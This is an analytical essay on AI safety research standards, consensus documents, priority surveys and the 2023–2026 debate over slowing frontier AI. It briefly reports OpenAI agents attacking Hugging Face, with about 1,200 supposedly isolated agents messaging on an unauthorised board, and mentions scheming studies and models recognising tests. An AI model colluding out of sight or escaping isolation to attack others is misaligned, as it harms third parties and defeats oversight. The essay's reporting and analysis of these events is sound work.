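The requirements become stricter as more depends on the claim. An exploratory paper mostly has to label its conjectures. A claim that a method reduces the risk of catastrophe needs adversarial testing or an independent replication. A claim used to justify releasing a model must meet all eight principles. Researchers could hold back dangerous or commercially sensitive material by redacting it, delaying its release or showing it only to vetted outsiders. A committee with at least one external member would have to approve the restriction, and a public log would record it.

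The code would have helped more in some of the four cases than in others. *AI 2027* had already released its source code and offered to pay people who found errors. An independent check before publication might have caught the main bug, since the critic exposed it by running the model backwards. In the scheming studies, a plan registered in advance would have forced researchers to say what result would count against their interpretation. The code would have helped less with LEAP, which already made its questions public and needed only a careful reader to compare them with the summary.

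There is still little evidence for the code. In Navaie's pilot of ten alignment papers, nine discussed their limitations seriously but only one met the standard for openness. In a separate audit of eight papers, agreement between raters was 0.79, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This suggests that people can apply the scoring system consistently, but it doesn't show that papers with high scores are more often right. The code also needs editing, because the list of duties defines its eighth principle as separating speculation from fact, while the scoring table defines it as relevance to decisions.

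The resources needed for replication are a bigger obstacle. A small field that replicates every major safety claim will have fewer people left for new research, and replicators may need access to models that only the original company controls. Navaie recognises that a laboratory would be at a disadvantage if it adopted the code and its rivals did not. Funders could start with the cheaper parts, such as paying outsiders to find mistakes. The AI Futures Project spent $1,000 on its two bounties, and the corrections that followed moved its model's median by more than two years.

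## How are shared priorities agreed, and has opinion on slowing AI changed?

AI safety researchers have produced several joint documents since 2023, and each contains mainly what every participant could accept. The leading companies' public position on slowing AI has changed a great deal. Almost none of their leaders signed a 2023 letter that called for a six-month pause, but by September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted a slower pace. It is harder to tell how many people changed their minds, because what they were being asked to support also changed.

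### Three ways to write a joint document

The extinction statement of May 2023, in which the Center for AI Safety called extinction risk from AI a global priority, is the shortest of these documents. The centre credits David Krueger with the idea of a one-sentence text. It said that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short statement would show how many experts shared that concern. Signatories didn't have to agree on an argument or a policy, because the sentence contained neither. Anyone who disagreed didn't sign, so nobody knows how many people refused or why.

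*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) came out of a conference in April 2025 with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. A planning committee of eight drafted it from existing research agendas, sent the draft to all the participants and revised it over several rounds of comments, aiming to keep "points of broad consensus". It leaves out policy research and divides technical work into three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems once they are in use.

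The contributors included Malo Bourgon of MIRI; staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta; and researchers from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. MIRI thinks nobody should build superintelligence, while several of the companies are trying to build it. They could still support the same list, because people who hope to release the next AI system and people who hope to prevent it can both want better tests.

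The list also depends on broad definitions. Song and colleagues define alignment as making AI meet "intended behaviour, goals, and values", which allows all three meanings that Jha and colleagues separated. Song and colleagues say they do not claim that their definitions are better than others. Using broad definitions was probably the only way to finish the document, but it means that some of the agreement may be only in wording.

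The *International AI Safety Report* has the most formal procedure. The British government appointed Yoshua Bengio to chair it, and he led a team of more than 30 writers for the 2026 edition. According to Bengio and colleagues, 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated one member of an advisory panel. Outside specialists read early drafts. The panel then commented on a full draft, as did senior advisers, companies and civil society organisations, and the writers decided which comments to accept.

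Governments have more power over the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change than over Bengio's report, because they approve the panel's summaries line by line. Bengio's writers can work faster, and no single government can weaken their text, but governments have less reason to feel bound by a text they didn't approve. The United States supported the first edition, then commented on drafts of the 2026 edition and declined to back it.

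| Document | Who wrote it | What happened to disagreement | What the text leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, 2023 | A non-profit, which then collected signatures | People who disagreed didn't sign | Probabilities, reasons and policies |
| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | A committee of eight, with comments from over 100 participants | The committee kept points of broad consensus | Policy, and any ranking of its three areas |
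| *International AI Safety Report*, 2026 | An independent team under a chair, with comments from a nominated panel | The writers described the opposing views | Policy recommendations |

### "Some experts" and "others"

Only the *International AI Safety Report* includes disagreement in its text. In the section on loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define as a situation where regaining control of AI is impossible or extremely costly, they write that some experts find outcomes as bad as human extinction plausible and others do not. They cite six sources for the first view and four for the second. They write that the two sides disagree about what AI systems will be able to do, whether the systems will tend to use those abilities against people, and where people will deploy them.

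This is more informative than a statement that hides the dispute, and people on both sides contributed to it. Sayash Kapoor was one of the writers, and Arvind Narayanan and Geoffrey Hinton were senior advisers. But "some" and "others" could describe an even split or a handful of dissenters. A minister who wants to know which has to consult surveys like those of AI Impacts.

A careful report also goes out of date quickly. The report covered evidence published before December 2025 and concluded that AI agents could not yet operate on their own for as long as a loss of control would require. Five months after publication, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The attack falls well short of the report's definition of loss of control, but anyone relying on the report that July would have had an outdated understanding of what agents could do.

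The Singapore Consensus has already been updated once. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) turned "societal resilience", meaning society's ability to withstand AI failures and misuse, from a subsection in the 2025 version into a fourth main area. They explain that a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention is not enough. They also name three topics that had become especially pressing: misuse, the safety of models that anyone can download, and AI systems that undermine oversight, for example by recognising when they are being tested.

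This is fairly good evidence that shared priorities respond to events, since the committee kept the same format and gave reasons for what it changed. The participants met in May, before the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack can't have been one of those reasons. But nobody had to say which topics should get less money in return.

Some of the same people produced the Singapore documents and the *International AI Safety Report*, so the agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. Bengio chaired the report and helped to steer the Singapore documents. Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann coordinated the writing in Singapore and also worked on the report, from which the Singapore committee took many of its proposals. All eight members of the 2025 Singapore committee also sat on the 14-member committee of 2026.

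### What people put first when they have to choose

Surveys can force people to choose between priorities, which joint documents usually don't. In a 2025 survey by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, 53 specialists rated 105 areas of technical research by importance and how much progress extra work would bring. Tests for dangerous abilities and methods for monitoring AI agents ranked near the top, which fits the emphasis in Singapore. But like the Singapore committee, the think tank asked only about technical work.

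The organisers of the February 2026 summit, whose attendees gave a median risk of 25%, asked each attendee to name up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources. Attendees most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, persuading companies, and relations between China and the United States. Technical safety research ranked tenth out of 14, chosen by 15% of respondents. The Singapore Consensus therefore leaves out most of the fields these leaders thought most needed money and people.

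Attendees also rated whether different risks should get more or less attention, from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The average for people using AI to seize power, for instance to set up a permanent dictatorship, was +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on it. For a takeover by misaligned AI, the field's original concern, the average was −0.14. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on this risk, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards less.

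Two objections make the negative figure less surprising. One critic pointed out that the question was ambiguous, since some people may have imagined a growing budget and voted for more of everything, while others may have imagined a fixed one and had to mark something down. The critic also complained that the organisers had put memos about AI-enabled dictatorship on the reading list before asking people whether it was important. An organiser replied that attendees had voted those memos up themselves, and that many had probably answered before reading them. A low score for more spending also doesn't mean people think a danger is small, since work on it may already get most of the money.

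The organisers also listed points of "broad consensus", including that the field is shorter of talented people than of money. They took these points from memos attendees had written rather than from a vote. A language model drafted most of the summary, and people then checked it. A theme that appears in many memos may be one that everyone accepts, or one that matters only to the people who were keen to write memos.

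### The pause letter divides the field

None of these documents settled whether companies should slow down. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, had raised that question in March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. In an open letter, it asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The laboratories were to spend the time agreeing on safety rules that outsiders could check. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed the letter.

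Supporters argued that AI was improving faster than anyone could learn to control it, so extra time was valuable whatever researchers did with it. They also thought a joint pause would let companies stop without losing business to competitors, which no company could do alone. Some expected the companies to ignore the letter but hoped it would make slowing down a respectable topic.

AI ethics researchers objected that the letter distracted from present harms, but many safety researchers had reservations too. Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought it asked for far too little, and called for an indefinite worldwide halt. Others thought a pause would make things worse. That September, Nora Belrose argued that alignment researchers learn by working with the most advanced models, so a pause would slow them down as well. She also warned of an "overhang", in which chips and methods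 would keep improving during the pause and companies would make a sudden jump when it ended. A third worry was that only careful companies would obey.

The overhang argument is weaker than it looks, because it assumes that companies keep buying chips they may not use, and a longer pause could cover chips too. The 2023 argument about learning from advanced models was stronger, because much of what researchers now know about scheming and about models recognising tests comes from systems more capable than GPT-4. But Belrose's opponents could reply that researchers had hardly finished studying GPT-4 when its successors arrived.

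No company paused because of the letter. Sam Altman said in April 2023 that he agreed with parts of it but that it lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so a six-month pause might not have disrupted his plans much.

### What happened in 2026, and in what order

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. In June, Amodei complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions were far too slow for a technology that, within four years, had come to write most of the code at major AI companies. He was therefore already worried about speed before the summer's best-known incident.

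OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatories at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The list later grew to 1,324, according to the software developer Simon Willison, and included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and its former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever.

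In the letter, AI company staff asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that would make a deliberate slowdown possible. Zvi Mowshowitz, who endorsed the request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, stressed that it was a request to prepare for future coordination, not to change the pace now. Some news reports, however, made the letter sound like a second pause letter. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), for example, said that staff had urged the government to slow AI down.

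The letter appeared eight days after OpenAI identified its agents, and the attack may have persuaded some people to sign, but the letter's argument doesn't depend on it. As Notebookcheck explains, the signatories wrote that leading companies may be close to automating AI research, after which the speed of human work would no longer limit progress, and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down first. The most alarming details of the attack can't have influenced them, because METR didn't report until 26 August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

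The day after the letter appeared, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI soon paused some of its own training. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier*, compares the mood in mid-August to a motor race under a yellow flag, except that the companies had no formal agreement to slow down.

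In early September Pachocki explained his reasons. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him as writing that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to responsibly keep expanding at full speed for much longer. On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies and cooperation between countries. Altman agreed almost at once, and Elon Musk also backed Amodei.

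### A delay and a ceiling

Both companies went further on 30 November. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text, until at least January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) puts the delay at six weeks or more. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company wanted a higher standard of safety than it had reached. Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to making them safer, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up for part of the delay.

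Amodei also proposed federal laws. One idea was a waiting period of about 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger new model to help build the next one, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a Chinese edition of the same article. He likened such rules to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor.

Hours later Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed an adjustable ceiling on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. A company would have to show that it could handle the risks of one level before moving to the next. They suggested measuring the levels by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Pachocki admitted that laboratories calculate it differently, so it would be hard to compare models from different companies. OpenAI didn't say what role governments should play or what would happen to a company that broke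 the limit.

### Changed minds or a changed demand?

The heads of the AI companies had acknowledged the danger well before 2026. Altman and Amodei both signed the extinction statement in 2023. In February of that year, OpenAI wrote that leading developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increased their computing power. The pause letter quoted this sentence and replied that the time had come. Altman's public disagreement with the letter was therefore about timing, and by 2026 he may have thought that the time was close.

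Company leaders' willingness to sign open letters has depended heavily on what the letters demanded. *What open letters have been written about AI safety* compares the earlier letters.

| Text | Demand | Support from heads of AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months | Only Musk |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Make the risk a global priority | All the major companies |
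| Superintelligence Statement, October 2025 | Ban superintelligence until it has broad scientific and public support | None that month |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Develop the means for a future slowdown | Amodei and others |

They signed the two texts that imposed no limits, but only Musk among them signed either of the two that did. *Pacing the Frontier* therefore doesn't show that they had come to agree with the pause letter. The essays of September and November are better evidence because they contain limits.

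A second explanation is that people already wanted a slower pace but could not act alone. Suppose each of two companies scores 4 if it races while its rival slows, 3 if both slow, 2 if both race, and 1 if it slows alone. Whatever its rival does, each company scores one point more by racing, so both race and get 2 when they could have had 3. If a regulator took 2 points from any company that raced, each would instead score one point more by slowing. Someone who held this view all along could, in February, drop a promise to stop alone and, in July, ask for an international agreement, without changing their mind.

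This explains most of the year's events, but not why Anthropic delayed its training in November without waiting for anyone else. Either its leaders had become more worried, or the company now stood to lose less by slowing alone than it would in the example.

Signing together also protects individuals. An employee who criticises the race alone may damage their career, but one who signs with a thousand others, including the chief executive, risks very little. Fear of standing out had probably kept some people quiet before. But by Willison's count, 1,134 of the 1,324 signatories had signed by the day of publication, so most did not need to see a long public list first. The organisers may, however, have told them how many others had joined.

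Critics prefer company interest as the explanation. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) asked whether the September call was a safety pause or a strategic retreat. Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, only 27% of it on serving paying customers. The other $6.5 billion paid for training, research and free users, so slower development could bring profits sooner. Anthropic sold shares to the public 11 days before it announced the delay, and their price rose 16% on the day of the announcement. But a broker had recommended the shares that day, and they had also entered a major index, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

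Slowing down also has drawbacks for a company. Hornstein found in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the September pledges had unsettled some businesses that depend on the two companies' models. The government had also begun to delay releases. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. A company that expects such interruptions may prefer predictable rules, even if it has not become more afraid of AI.

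David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to obtain rules that would protect it from competitors. Critics felt vindicated in October 2026, when a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress leaked. An Anthropic lobbyist promised to revise the part on whether federal rules would override state laws, and Amodei's November essay said that states should stay free to adopt stricter laws. Public criticism seems to have worked on that point, at least. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the wider accusation because he thinks businesses capture regulators slowly and out of sight, and lose influence when an issue becomes as politically prominent as AI.

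Competition law gives companies a legitimate reason to involve the government. If rivals agree to produce less, a court may treat them as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. This legal risk helps explain why the employees addressed the government rather than their managers.

I think the evidence suggests that some company leaders really did come to see the problem as more urgent, on top of a belief they had held for years. Pachocki gave a specific technical reason, and Anthropic moved staff as well as publishing an essay. A clearer test will come in January 2027, since Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety.

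There is no good measurement of opinion on slowing AI among safety researchers outside the companies. The summit organisers did not list a pause among the fields they asked about, and one attendee complained that it deserved its own category. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, roughly a third of machine-learning researchers wanted slower progress and slightly more wanted faster progress. Asking similar researchers the same question today would show more reliably than open letters whether opinion has changed.

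### Those who still object

Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down. Nvidia earns more when others build more AI, so his interest is as obvious as Anthropic's, but neither interest is evidence of who is right. President Trump has also been sceptical of slowing down. The new proposals don't resolve Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about concentrated power. Amodei wants his rules to cover only developers at or near the frontier, but he leaves regulators to decide where the frontier begins.

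Other critics think the companies are still going much too fast. MIRI wants a halt rather than a managed pace, and thinks researchers need far longer than six weeks. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives by rushing towards AI that improves itself.

The old worry about reckless competitors has also become more concrete. In the 2026 Singapore document, Bengio and colleagues estimate that models anyone can download are 3 to 12 months behind the best private ones. If the leading companies all stopped for six weeks while the developers of downloadable models continued, the leaders would lose between about an eighth and almost half of that lead. They might lose less, because some followers train their models on the leaders' outputs and would have less to copy.
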